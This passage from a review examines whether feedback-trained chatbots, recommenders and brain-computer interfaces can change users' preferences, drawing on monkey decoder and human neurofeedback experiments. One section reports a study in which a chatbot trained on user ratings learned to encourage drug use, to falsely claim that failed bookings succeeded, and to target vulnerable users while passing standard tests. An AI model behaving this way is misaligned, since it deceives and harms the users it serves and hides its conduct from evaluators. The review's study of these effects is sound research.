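Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners then often cooperated, although the reward had not changed, because selection had favoured those that happened to benefit from their own earlier investments. Even without selection, a common algorithm called Q-learning failed in three of five runs because its own behaviour made past and present moves hard to tell apart.

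The team also simulated a news recommender that was scored on how well it predicted clicks. They assumed that showing people a topic increases their interest in it, so users' interests were certain to drift somewhat. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

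### Evidence from language models trained on feedback

These models and simulations assume how the user will respond to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a real language model learns from user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each batch of conversations, the team trained the chatbot towards the highly rated ones and away from the poorly rated ones.

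Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, users wanted encouragement for habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to give it. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, but the user could not see the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk the user out of travelling. In a third, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, and gave better ratings later if they did it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

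The team also ran a version of the first setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot replaced its lies with subtler attempts to discourage users from taking their trip.

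The chatbot mostly exploited responses that users already had. For example, the users who wanted encouragement for drug use wanted it before training began. The cigarette setting comes closest to option B, because the chatbot changed what users did and got higher ratings as a result. But the conversations were only one or two turns long, and the researchers had written the link between smoking and later ratings into the simulation. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The study is therefore strong evidence that feedback training teaches a chatbot to find and exploit users' existing vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence that it teaches one to create new preferences.

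In 2024 it was unclear how much of chatbots' flattery came from training on human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that their tendency to agree with users increases significantly during this training.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with a chatbot for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations that could cause such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When distortion had actually occurred, ratings were still above average if it affected users' beliefs, but well below average if it affected their value judgements or actions. So ratings may offer some protection once people notice the consequences. However, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

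*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people that tested whether exposure to an AI changes what people want. The researchers adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. The "neural" in the title refers to the chatbot's artificial network, and the researchers did not record anyone's brain activity. Over four weeks, how much participants liked the relationship-seeking AI diverged from how much they wanted to continue with it, a pattern that can accompany dependence. Their psychosocial health did not discernibly improve. These results are better evidence than any simulation that what people want can be changed, but the researchers set the chatbot's behaviour themselves, whereas the system Williams and colleagues studied learned its behaviour from simulated users.

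### Brain signals as a reward

People can stop giving a chatbot good ratings once they notice that it is flattering them. They have less control over an error-related potential, an involuntary change in the EEG when someone sees a mistake. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, treats the use of such involuntary signals as an advantage, because a robot can learn from an observer without interrupting them. But when users can't withhold the reward, they also lose one way to resist the system's influence.

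Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles with this reward:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

Here p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the observer saw an error, and α sets the weight given to the brain signal. With no brain signal, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. Success rose to 37% with α at 0.3 and fell to 14% with α at 0.5, when the arm became too cautious. Results varied widely between attempts. For nearly all observers, the signal sped up learning, even when the decoder was only moderately accurate.

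The arm could not have influenced anyone, because the EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment. For his or her thesis, Kim also fed the decoder recordings from this dataset as if they were live. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes a driving system even further removed from a live brain, in which a model predicts from images of the road how a brain would respond, and the prediction becomes part of the reward.

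In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 10 people looking at AI-generated pictures and decoded, with 80.68% accuracy, whether they were satisfied. If the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and an image generator made a new picture. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% for the first image to 92%. Because the comparison was with the first image, rewriting the prompt might have helped even without the brain signal. None of the AI models learned from the responses, and the team measured satisfaction with the images, not whether people's tastes changed.

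The system in *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) came closer to optimising a brain response. Ten participants memorised a picture and then viewed others while the system recorded their EEG. It scored how closely each response resembled a target EEG pattern and used the scores to choose and generate the next pictures. Over ten steps, participants rated the pictures as increasingly similar to the one they had memorised.

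In a separate task, the system was meant to improve participants' mood, using their own ratings as the reward instead of EEG. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from sad to happy. This rise doesn't show that the system changed the participants, because the pictures changed from step to step and the system may have found ones they already enjoyed. To show a change in the participants, the team would have needed to present the same picture before and after the task and find a different response.

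Better decoding would not remove the incentive to change what users want. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes training AI models with "reinforcement learning from human brain", partly because ratings capture only some of what people value, but adds that training on brain data remains largely unexplored for higher mental functions. Signals that track what people value more closely than ratings do could reduce errors about what a user wants now. But if the system has changed what the user wants, a perfect decoder will detect the new preference, and the system will be rewarded based on it.

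### Neuroadaptive overfitting

An adaptive system can also fail a user whose goals never change. In September 2026, Nagarajan introduced the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for cases where a BCI adapts its assistance to a short-term measure of success and drifts away from the user's lasting goals. For example, a speech BCI might learn that its user accepts short, bland sentences fastest and offer more of them. Acceptance would rise, but the sentences would express less of what the user meant.

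The definition requires that the assistance change over repeated use in response to the user's signals or behaviour, that a short-term measure improve, and that a lasting goal specified in advance suffer. If the assistance is too strong but never adapts, Nagarajan calls it over-assistance. Decoding errors do not count either, because the fault must lie in how the system helps. The idea draws on overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its data too closely to work well elsewhere, and on flattery in chatbots.

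As a safeguard, Nagarajan proposes a controller that sets the pace of assistance based on the decoder's evidence, the uncertainty, the stakes, the user's fatigue or effort, and the goals the user or clinician has set.

| Pace | When it applies | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Intent is clear and little is at stake | Completes a word or smooths a movement |
| Guarded | Intent is moderately uncertain | Offers ranked alternatives, shows its confidence or asks for a quick confirmation |
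| Slow | Uncertainty is high, or an error could harm safety, agency or treatment | Asks for explicit confirmation, holds back or returns control |

A system could act on a request for tea immediately but require explicit confirmation before acting on a refusal of medical treatment, even when the decoder's confidence is fairly high. In rehabilitation, it might delay assistance and let patients struggle, because effort and mistakes help them relearn a movement. Frequent confirmation is tiring, though, and some users may prefer speed to fine control.

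Nagarajan also proposes a way to separate the effects of assistance from those of decoding. Researchers would feed identical decoded signals to several versions of the system, such as the decoder alone, with sentence completion, and with completion that accounts for uncertainty. Any difference in the output would then come from the assistance. Users could judge whether each version expressed what they meant.

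This is a good test of how assistance affects a single sentence, but it would miss much of the influence assistance has over time. If weeks of completions change how someone tries to speak, the change will appear in later brain signals, which the test holds constant. Nagarajan's other suggestions are better suited to detecting such changes. They include following users over time, varying the amount of assistance and withdrawing it under controlled conditions.

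Nagarajan's paper is a proposal and contains no experiments, so the frequency of neuroadaptive overfitting is unknown. Requiring lasting goals to be specified in advance makes the overfitting measurable, but also gives priority to the user's earlier preferences. A user who has come to prefer short sentences might reasonably object to a test that counts that change as harm.

### Which BCIs meet the conditions

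A BCI can learn to change its user's preferences only if part of it adapts to the user's responses. Threshold-based implants for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease do not learn from a reward. Their stimulation may still change a patient, but they cannot learn which changes would raise a score.

The speech BCI used by the man with ALS adapts by retraining on sentences he has confirmed. Its accuracy would improve if he kept to phrases it decodes well, so in Krueger and colleagues' terms, there is an incentive to change him. But retraining fits the decoder to past sentences and does not reward it for affecting future ones, which should keep the incentive hidden. That could change if a company tried several versions on its users and kept whichever had the highest acceptance rate after a month, because it would be selecting among learners much as population-based training does.

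The system also needs enough bandwidth, but the reward can carry very little information. A thumbs-up is a single yes or no, and so is the output of the satisfaction decoder built by Zhang and colleagues. If the responses in the picture illustration were yes-or-no answers and the decoder misread one in five, the initial gap between A and B would shrink from 0.10 to 0.06. The system could still detect the gap, but it would need more showings. The range of things a system can offer probably matters more. A system that writes sentences or generates pictures has many more ways to influence what someone wants than a cursor decoder does.

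Finally, the user's response has to change with exposure, stay changed long enough for the system to benefit, and produce more reward than before. This is the condition that brain signals are least certain to meet. An error response to a robot dropping a cup should be hard to change because it depends on a visible fact, but responses to pictures, suggested wording or companionship don't depend on one.

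Implants for depression raise a different problem, because they are meant to change the user's state. A stimulator that learned from a decoded mood signal would be working as intended when it changed the patient to raise its reward. But the signal is only a proxy for mood, so the device might learn to normalise it without making the patient feel better.

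## Experiments on how decoders change brain activity during movement control

The effect a closed-loop system can have on its user depends partly on how much the user's brain activity can change. Experiments on movement control measure this most clearly, because the researchers write the decoder and so know exactly which patterns of activity will move a cursor. Most users in these experiments have been monkeys with implanted electrodes.

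### Rewarding a single neuron

In 1969, the neuroscientist Eberhard Fetz showed that monkeys can learn to change the firing of a single neuron in the motor cortex to earn food. The review *Volitional enhancement of firing synchrony and oscillation by neuronal operant conditioning* explains the method as operant conditioning, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because a reward follows it. The monkeys could earn the reward without making any visible movement. Clicks gave them feedback. For comparison, they had periods with neither food nor clicks.

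Research on BCIs for movement began in the same part of the brain, according to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023). A modern decoder combines dozens or hundreds of signals. A monkey that can raise the firing of any one neuron may still be unable to produce every combination of activity, because neurons in a network influence one another.

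### A picture of low-dimensional activity

We can plot the firing rates of three neurons at each moment as a point in a room. The first two rates set the point's position on the floor, and the third sets its height. If the neurons fired independently, the points would eventually fill the room. But if the third neuron always fired at the average rate of the other two, every point would lie on one tilted sheet, and two numbers would be enough to locate it. Such activity is low-dimensional, meaning that it varies in fewer ways than there are neurons. Neuroscientists call the sheet the intrinsic manifold.

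Suppose a decoder sets the cursor's speed to the first neuron's firing rate minus the second's. If an experimenter reverses the subtraction, the monkey has to relearn which pattern does what, but it already produces every pattern it needs. The experimenter could instead set the speed to the third neuron's rate minus the average of the other two. In all the monkey's familiar patterns, the third rate equals that average, so none of them moves the cursor. To regain control, the monkey would have to make the third neuron fire independently of the other two.

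### What monkeys can learn in a few hours

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested whether this difference matters in a real brain. They recorded 85 to 91 signals from the motor cortex of two rhesus monkeys. Each signal consisted of the nerve impulses picked up by one electrode. They used a ten-dimensional manifold instead of a two-dimensional sheet, and it described well how the signals rose and fell together.

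Their decoder first reduced the signals to ten shared patterns, then turned those patterns into a cursor velocity. Each day, a monkey started with a decoder it could use easily and moved the cursor to one of eight targets in each trial. After a few hundred trials, the researchers switched to a new decoder. In some sessions they changed only the second step, so that familiar patterns pushed the cursor in new directions. In others they changed the first step, so that good control required patterns outside the manifold.

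Both kinds of decoder change impaired control about equally at first. In 42 sessions with a decoder inside the manifold, the monkeys regained proficient control within the 400 to 600 trials available. In 54 sessions with a decoder outside it, their control remained poor. When the researchers then restored the original decoder, monkeys that had just learned a decoder inside the manifold were briefly worse with the original one, a sign that their brain activity had changed. The monkeys showed no such aftereffect following sessions with a decoder outside the manifold.

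Sadtler and colleagues also ruled out several simpler explanations. The two kinds of decoder differed from the original by similar angles and required similar changes in each neuron's preferred movement direction. The monkeys hardly moved their hands with either kind, and they did not get better at learning new decoders as the study went on. The result supports an assumption in Merel and colleagues' 2015 model, which penalised encodings that changed the correlations between neurons too much.

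The same group later analysed 48 experiments with decoders inside the manifold, this time including a third monkey, and calculated what activity different learning strategies would produce. Even inside the manifold, the monkeys kept almost the same collection of patterns and assigned them to different movements, so a pattern that had once gone with moving left might now go with moving up. They did not produce new patterns suited to the new decoder, although that would have been the most effective strategy. Nor did they increase activity in the dimensions that the new decoder had weakened and reduce it in those that it had strengthened.

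This strategy limited how quickly the monkeys could reach targets. After one to two hours, they still took longer than with the original decoder, and their times matched those calculated for a fixed collection of patterns. They did not produce new patterns, which could have made them faster.

Dadarlat and colleagues describe this kind of fast learning, which takes tens to hundreds of trials, as consistent with re-aiming, in which the user deliberately or unknowingly aims away from the target to compensate for the decoder's error. So a decoder can quickly change which brain activity goes with which intention, but it can't quickly make the brain produce whatever pattern its designer chooses.

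### What changes over days and weeks

With more time, monkeys can learn patterns outside the manifold. In an experiment by Oby and colleagues, whose summary is quoted in *Re-skilling the brain* (Bownds, 2019), monkeys developed new patterns over several days and used them to control the cursor. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes*, the study established a causal link between the new patterns and the new behaviour. Such a link is hard to prove in ordinary learning because nobody knows exactly how each neuron contributes to a movement, whereas in a BCI the decoder's equations specify each neuron's contribution.

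The manifold therefore limits how fast a brain can adapt to a decoder more than it limits what the brain can eventually do. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, by Ganguly and Carmena, supports this with another monkey experiment, in which they trained a decoder once and then left it unchanged. Lebedev (2017) writes in a commentary on the paper that populations of just 10 to 15 neurons changed their activity over several weeks and settled into a stable arrangement that gave accurate control. The monkeys even learned decoders whose weights the researchers had shuffled at random among the neurons. According to Dadarlat and colleagues, monkeys can recall a learned mapping, which resists interference from other learning, much as a natural motor skill does.

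Over days, the changes also become more specific. Re-aiming shifts the activity of all the neurons in a population. Researchers can test whether longer training does more than that by recording both neurons that the decoder uses and neurons that it doesn't. *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning* describes such an experiment with two monkeys and a fixed decoder. Dadarlat and colleagues report that, across studies of this kind, the two groups of neurons come to behave differently even when the neurons are immediate neighbours. Sleep may be necessary for this difference to develop.

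The review cites evidence that a decoder can also cause changes far beyond the neurons it uses, across the cortex and in deeper structures, including the striatum, which is involved in learning from reward. When researchers blocked plasticity in the striatum, animals could lose the ability to learn to use a decoder that recorded only from the motor cortex.

Some of these changes do not affect performance, so cursor movements alone would not reveal them. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) studied BCI users who learned a new task and then returned to a familiar one. Performance on the familiar task did not necessarily decline, but the brain activity behind it had become more suitable for the new task. The researchers call this a "memory trace" and compare it to a skier who takes up snowboarding and then goes back to skis.

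Gurnani and colleagues (2026) examine whether neural dynamics, the way one pattern of activity leads to the next, also influence which decoders an animal can learn. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* tested abrupt changes of decoder in a simulated network. Only changes outside the manifold disrupted performance. In the monkeys, both kinds of change disrupted control equally at first because the researchers had chosen them to. The simulation is therefore more informative about how badly a new decoder can disrupt control than about how quickly a brain recovers.

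### When the decoder adapts too

In all these experiments, the decoder stayed the same while the monkey learned. A device for everyday use often can't keep its decoder fixed, because the recorded signals drift. Orsborn and colleagues (2014), in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, asked whether useful learning can still happen when the decoder keeps changing. They updated the decoder to improve the monkeys' early control and to compensate for changes in the recorded neurons. They also tested whether the brain's normal control of the arm would interfere, by having the monkeys steer a cursor both with and without moving their arms.

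The monkeys' neural activity changed in useful ways as the decoder was updated. Their performance improved, they retained the skill, and they could still use it despite the competing arm movements. The brain can therefore learn a stable skill even while the decoder adapts.

In *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns*, Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022) recorded EEG from the whole scalp while people learned to use a BCI. The preprint reports that the manifold of neural activity patterns stretched along movement-related features when the decoder was fixed, but not when the researchers constantly recalibrated it. One explanation is that users have less need to learn when the decoder adapts to them. If so, an adaptive decoder could change its user's brain activity less than a fixed one does, at least when its only objective is to decode accurately.

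### Working out who learned

When performance improves, the user, the decoder or both may have learned. Merel and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes when both learn. User and decoder may achieve something together that neither could achieve alone, or they may do no better than if only one had changed. The researchers note that published results hint at a joint benefit, but that it is often unclear whether the user or the decoder produced the improvement.

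Several controls help to separate these explanations.

| Control | Result if the user learned | Result if only the decoder learned |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the decoder fixed | Performance still improves | Performance stops improving |
| Bring back the original decoder | Control is briefly worse than it used to be | Control returns to its old level at once |
| Run the user's early brain activity through the final decoder | It works less well than later activity | It works about as well as later activity |
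| Withhold feedback from the user | The improvement shrinks or disappears | The improvement continues |

Ganguly and Carmena used the first control, and Sadtler's team used both. *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training for the Cybathlon* provides a human example of the first. It describes one competitor in the Cybathlon, a contest for people who use assistive technology, who controlled an EEG-based BCI by imagining movements. After more than a year without using the BCI, he performed as well as before, even though nobody had recalibrated the decoder. He must have retained the skill, but a single user can't show how common this is.

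*Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface* illustrates the last control. Fifteen healthy people practised for five days with an EEG decoder that distinguished between two imagined syllables, and the researchers found that feedback was necessary for learning. If they had not compared practice with and without feedback, they could not have ruled out that people improved by getting used to the task.

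Running old brain activity through a new decoder requires no further sessions, but it leaves out the corrections people make in live use when they see the cursor go wrong. Dadarlat and colleagues warn that a decoder that performs better on recordings may bring little benefit in live use. A few minutes of live control with each decoder would be a better test, provided that this is too little time for the user to learn much.

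A more specific control changes the decoder's weights for only some of the neurons. Higher motivation or better concentration would probably affect all the neurons in a similar way, so if the neurons with altered weights change differently from the rest, the brain has adapted to that particular decoder. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* describes a series of monkey experiments with this design. According to Dadarlat and colleagues, the monkeys' adaptation combined changes across the whole population with changes specific to the neurons whose weights were altered.

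When user and decoder both adapt, as they did in the forearm experiment in Washington, none of these controls can fully separate their contributions, because the user's learning depends on the decoder and the decoder's updates depend on what the user does. To find out whether co-adaptation brings a joint benefit, researchers would need to give a comparable group the same amount of practice with a good fixed decoder.

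### The same limits in people

In June 2026, *Nature Neuroscience* published the first test of the manifold idea in the human brain, by Busch, Fincke and colleagues. The preprint, *Accelerated learning of a noninvasive human brain-computer interface via manifold geometry*, describes volunteers steering an avatar through a virtual-reality game while lying in an fMRI scanner. The decoder used activity in brain regions that support spatial navigation rather than those that issue motor commands. Participants learned to control the avatar in under an hour, according to DigiconAsia's *Researchers develop fast non-invasive brain-computer interface using brain geometry* (2026).

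The researchers then changed how brain activity moved the avatar. Participants could learn to steer again only when the new mapping fitted their manifold, and they did so by aligning their brain activity with the new mapping.

The human result agrees with the monkey results even though the recording method, the brain regions and the task were all different. Aaron Batista, who helped to lead the 2014 monkey study, calls the human result "a huge development" in University of Pittsburgh's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026). He also says that "breaking those ensembles and building new ones is a slow, gradual process", which fits the monkeys' progress over several days. Participants in the scanner may likewise have failed to learn because they had too little time.

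In an earlier study, Sakellaridi and colleagues (2019) found a similar limit in a person with tetraplegia who had electrodes in AIP, part of the parietal cortex. They changed the decoder in several ways, and the participant adapted when a mental strategy, such as aiming elsewhere, could compensate for the change. When no such strategy was adequate, AIP did not adapt, although they note that more training might have helped. Dadarlat and colleagues suggest that the parietal cortex may learn mainly by re-aiming because it represents the goals of movements. In the motor cortex, by contrast, monkeys have learned a wide range of mappings over several days. How much a decoder can change its user may therefore depend on where the electrodes are.

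Given these limits, a designer can fit the decoder to patterns the person already produces, which makes it easier to learn and leaves the brain more or less unchanged, or require new patterns and train the person over many days. Batista hopes that work on guiding learning will help people recover movement after a stroke, when treatment is meant to change the brain.

### When users know that a machine is decoding their pain

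A brain can also change in ways that make decoding worse. In *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface*, Zhang, Yoshida and colleagues (2020) built a system meant to reduce pain by learning from brain activity. On the first day, 19 healthy people received strong and weak electric shocks to the left hand while in an fMRI scanner. The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish strong shocks from weak ones using activity in the insula, a region involved in processing pain.

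On the second day, a computer chose between the strong and weak stimulators without information about which was which. After each shock, the decoder estimated the probability that it had been strong. The computer used this estimate as its reward signal and increasingly chose the stimulator that seemed to cause less pain. The researchers told participants that the computer could help them more if it could read their pain reliably. Most responded by using a mental strategy, such as focusing on the pain.

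The system modestly reduced the share of strong shocks, to 43.5% against the 50% expected by chance. But the signal from the insula became less informative. In part of the left insula, the accuracy of decoders trained separately for each day fell from 67.8% to 57.5%. This drop is probably overestimated, because the researchers found the area by searching the brain for places where accuracy had changed. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 63.0% in the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, which helps to regulate pain.

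When the researchers trained a new insula decoder on the second day's data, it was right only 56% of the time, no better than the original decoder on the same data. The poorer performance therefore seems to have come from the information becoming harder to find in the insula, rather than from an outdated decoder. Zhang, Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the insula was also representing participants' uncertainty about the next shock, which interfered with the pain signal. They recommend retraining the decoder periodically while the system is running. Given these results, the decoder might also need to use signals from other brain regions.

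All participants had the ordinary session on the first day and the closed-loop session on the second, so fatigue or familiarity could have contributed to the effects seen on the second day. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that novelty and anxiety should have mattered less by then. Differences in the shocks are a less likely explanation, because most participants received a first-day sequence taken from another participant's second day, and shock strength did not differ significantly between the days.

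Participants' experience of pain changed as well. On the second day, they rated shocks as more painful when they were less certain what was coming. Their ratings showed no such relation on the first day, but the difference between the days was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with EEG, tested whether any effect outlasted the session. Before and after using the closed-loop system, 28 people rated a heat stimulus that rose from 45°C to 46°C and then fell back. Their ratings rose and fell more sharply with the temperature after using the system than before. A control group of 28 people showed no such increase.

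The control group received painful stimuli while listening to an audiobook, without EEG, and were not told to cooperate with a machine. It is therefore unclear whether the decoding mattered or the other group just paid more attention to their pain. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell a third group that a computer was decoding their pain when it was choosing shocks at random.

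The researchers set the goal in all these experiments. The monkeys worked for rewards, the volunteers in the scanner steered the avatar as instructed, and the pain system was programmed to favour weaker shocks, which the participants presumably wanted anyway. A decoder could change the brain activity and strategies people used to reach the goal, and in the pain study perhaps how the shocks felt, but the researchers did not measure whether it changed what anyone wanted. To test that, they would have to reward brain activity connected with liking or choosing something, as experiments on training preferences do.

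## Experiments that change preferences, confidence or feelings through brain feedback

Decoded neurofeedback lets researchers reward the brain activity that goes with liking something. In a typical experiment, a person in an fMRI scanner tries to make a disk on a screen grow, and the disk grows when a decoder detects the pattern the experimenter chose.

### Learning to like or dislike a face

Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, used this method to change how much people liked particular faces. Each participant rated 400 photographs of faces from 1 (least liked) to 10 (most liked). On another day, they rated 240 of the faces again in the scanner: the 100 they had liked most, the 100 they had liked least and 40 neutral ones. The team used these scans to build a separate decoder for each person. It estimated the person's rating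 from a weighted sum of activity at about 220 points in the cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner side of each half of the brain. The team had compared seven brain regions in a pilot with three people, and the cingulate cortex had given the best estimates.

Training took three days. In each trial, the participant saw one of 15 neutral faces for half a second and then had six seconds to change their brain activity in whatever way they could. Six seconds later, a green disk appeared, and larger disks earned more money, up to 3,000 yen a day. The researchers gave no other guidance. For 12 participants, the size of the disk followed the estimated rating, so they earned most when their activity resembled their response to a face they liked. For another 12, it followed 11 minus the estimated rating, which rewarded activity resembling their response to a face they disliked. By the third day,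 both groups had learned to shift their activity in the rewarded direction. By then, each participant had seen every training face about 32 times.

Twenty minutes after the last session, the participants rated the faces again. Ratings of the training faces had risen by about 0.6 points in the first group and fallen by slightly less in the second, according to Brown University's *With MRI technique, brain scientists induce feelings about faces* (2016). Both changes were statistically significant. Ratings of 15 other neutral faces not shown during training did not change significantly in either group.

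Six more people saw the same faces outside the scanner while counting changes in a dot's brightness, and their ratings did not change significantly. This control group is weak because it was small and its members never tried to enlarge the disk. Comparing the two trained groups is more informative because they had the same instructions and range of disk sizes, and earned about the same amount. Familiarity with the faces, or a mental link between the faces and money, would therefore have changed both groups' ratings in the same direction.

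The participants did not work out what the disk measured. When the researchers explained the experiment and asked them to guess their group, they did no better than chance. They are therefore unlikely to have changed their ratings to please the researchers.

The experiment comes closest to showing a change in preferences, one of the four kinds of change a BCI might cause. But the effect was small, it concerned faces that participants had no strong feelings about, and Shibata and colleagues measured it only once, on the day training ended. They measured only ratings, not whether participants would rather look at, meet or trust the people they had learned to like. Brown University reports that the team thought weeks of training might produce stronger feelings. The researchers acknowledged that someone could misuse the technique as "a kind of brainwashing", and said it might therefore be good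 if its effects proved limited.

### Why the correlation falls from 0.78 to 0.57

If the feedback changed the ratings, the people whose brain activity shifted most should also have changed their ratings most. Shibata and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between the two changes across all 24 trained participants, where 1 is a perfect relationship. This is the only figure in Brown University's account, but much of the correlation comes from combining two groups that the researchers had trained in opposite directions. An invented example with six people shows why.

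| Person | Trained towards | Shift in brain activity | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Liking | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| B | Liking | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| C | Liking | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| D | Disliking | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| E | Disliking | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| F | Disliking | −0.8 | −0.5 |

Within each group, people whose brain activity shifted more did not change their ratings more. Person C's activity shifted twice as far as person A's, but their ratings changed by the same amount. The correlation across all six people is still 0.94, because one group has only positive numbers and the other has only negative ones. If we reverse the signs for D, E and F so that everyone's numbers have the same sign, the correlation drops to zero.

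When Shibata and colleagues reversed the signs for the lower-preference group, the correlation between brain activity and rating changes dropped from 0.78 to 0.57. The share of the variation in rating changes associated with brain activity, which is the square of the correlation, therefore fell from 61% to 32%. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.62 for the higher-preference group and 0.50 for the lower-preference group.

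A real relationship therefore remains after the correction, but 24 people are too few to measure it precisely. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.57 in this sample is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. The cause could also run the other way, since someone who had started to like a face for another reason would probably produce more of the brain activity that goes with liking when they saw it. The better evidence that feedback changed the ratings is that the researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups, and the groups' ratings then moved in opposite directions.

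### More confidence without more accuracy

*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (Cortese, Amano and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to people's confidence in their own judgements. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots, decided whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The team built a decoder that distinguished high from low confidence using activity in the frontal and parietal cortex. Ten participants then trained for two days towards high confidence and two days towards low confidence, with a week in between and the order varied across participants.

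Confidence rose in 9 of 10 participants after training towards high confidence and fell in 7 of 10 after training towards low confidence. If confidence had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least 16 of the 20 changes would have matched the direction of training about 0.6% of the time. This calculation treats the two results from each person as independent, which they may not be. Participants' accuracy did not change. They could not tell which training they had received first, with five guessing correctly and four guessing wrong.

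The evidence is stronger for raising confidence than for lowering it. Training towards high confidence raised ratings by about 0.4 points in the first week, and training towards low confidence had a smaller effect. Training in either direction had only about 40% as much effect in the second week as in the first. Cortese and colleagues scaled up the second week's results to compensate, but even then the fall in confidence was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.047).

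The experiment by Cortese and colleagues contains some evidence that the effects last. When participants returned for the second week, their average confidence was still close to its level after the first week's training. A change that lasts a week could matter to a BCI user, because confidence affects practical decisions such as whether to check a sentence before the device speaks it. However, the researchers tested only judgements about dots.

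### Training people who don't know they are in training

The participants in the face and confidence experiments knew that their brain activity controlled the disk, but they did not know what the disk measured. In an experiment that Ramot and colleagues published in 2016, participants did not know that their brain activity controlled the rewards they received, which depended on activity in two areas of their visual cortex. They thought they were taking part in a study of how the brain processes rewards, according to *Neurofeedback*, an article on the technique's potential for abuse and its regulation in the United States.

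Some participants learned to produce the activity that earned more rewards. The connections between areas of their brains, measured by how closely the activity in two areas rises and falls together, also changed. A researcher quoted in the Weizmann Institute's *Learning without One's Knowledge* calls the changes "very mild and transient".

In a later experiment, the changes lasted longer. *Direct modulation of aberrant brain network connectivity through real-time NeuroFeedback* reports that covert feedback changed the connections between distant brain networks in 15 of 17 participants, including patients whose networks were connected abnormally. The researchers retested some participants up to a year later and found no sign that the effect had faded.

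These two experiments are evidence that a person can learn from brain feedback without intending to, and that the effect can last. They are not evidence that covert feedback changes what people want, because a change in how two brain areas work together may not affect preferences. Even combined with the face experiment, they don't show that someone could acquire a lasting preference without knowing they had been trained. Researchers would have to test this directly.

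### How far the results generalise

The face experiment had 12 people in each trained group, and the confidence experiment had ten people in total. When samples are this small, only large effects reach statistical significance, so published results tend to overestimate the true effect.

The confidence experiment also did not use a random sample. Seven of the 17 people who took part in the first scans did not go on to the training. Some could not or did not want to come back, and the researchers excluded others because the decoder could not read their confidence well enough. This was reasonable because feedback from an inaccurate decoder would not reward the intended activity. But the results therefore apply to people whose brain activity is easy to decode, and the average effect in everyone else might be smaller or absent.

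The best way to run the training is also uncertain. In *A simulation-based approach to improve decoded neurofeedback performance*, Oblak, Sulzer and Lewis-Peacock point out that researchers had no empirical basis for the timing and data processing they chose in earlier experiments on fear, perception, confidence and facial preference. Poor choices could have made the training less effective, so the method might be able to produce larger effects than the small ones found in these experiments.

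For now, the method would be hard to use on someone outside a laboratory. Each trained participant in the face experiment spent about 50 minutes in scans to build the decoder, then about an hour in training scans on each of three days. Those nearly four hours in an fMRI scanner changed the ratings of 15 faces by about half a point. A decoder built for one person would also probably not have worked for another. Shibata and colleagues found no point in the cingulate cortex where the decoder's weights were consistently positive or consistently negative across participants.

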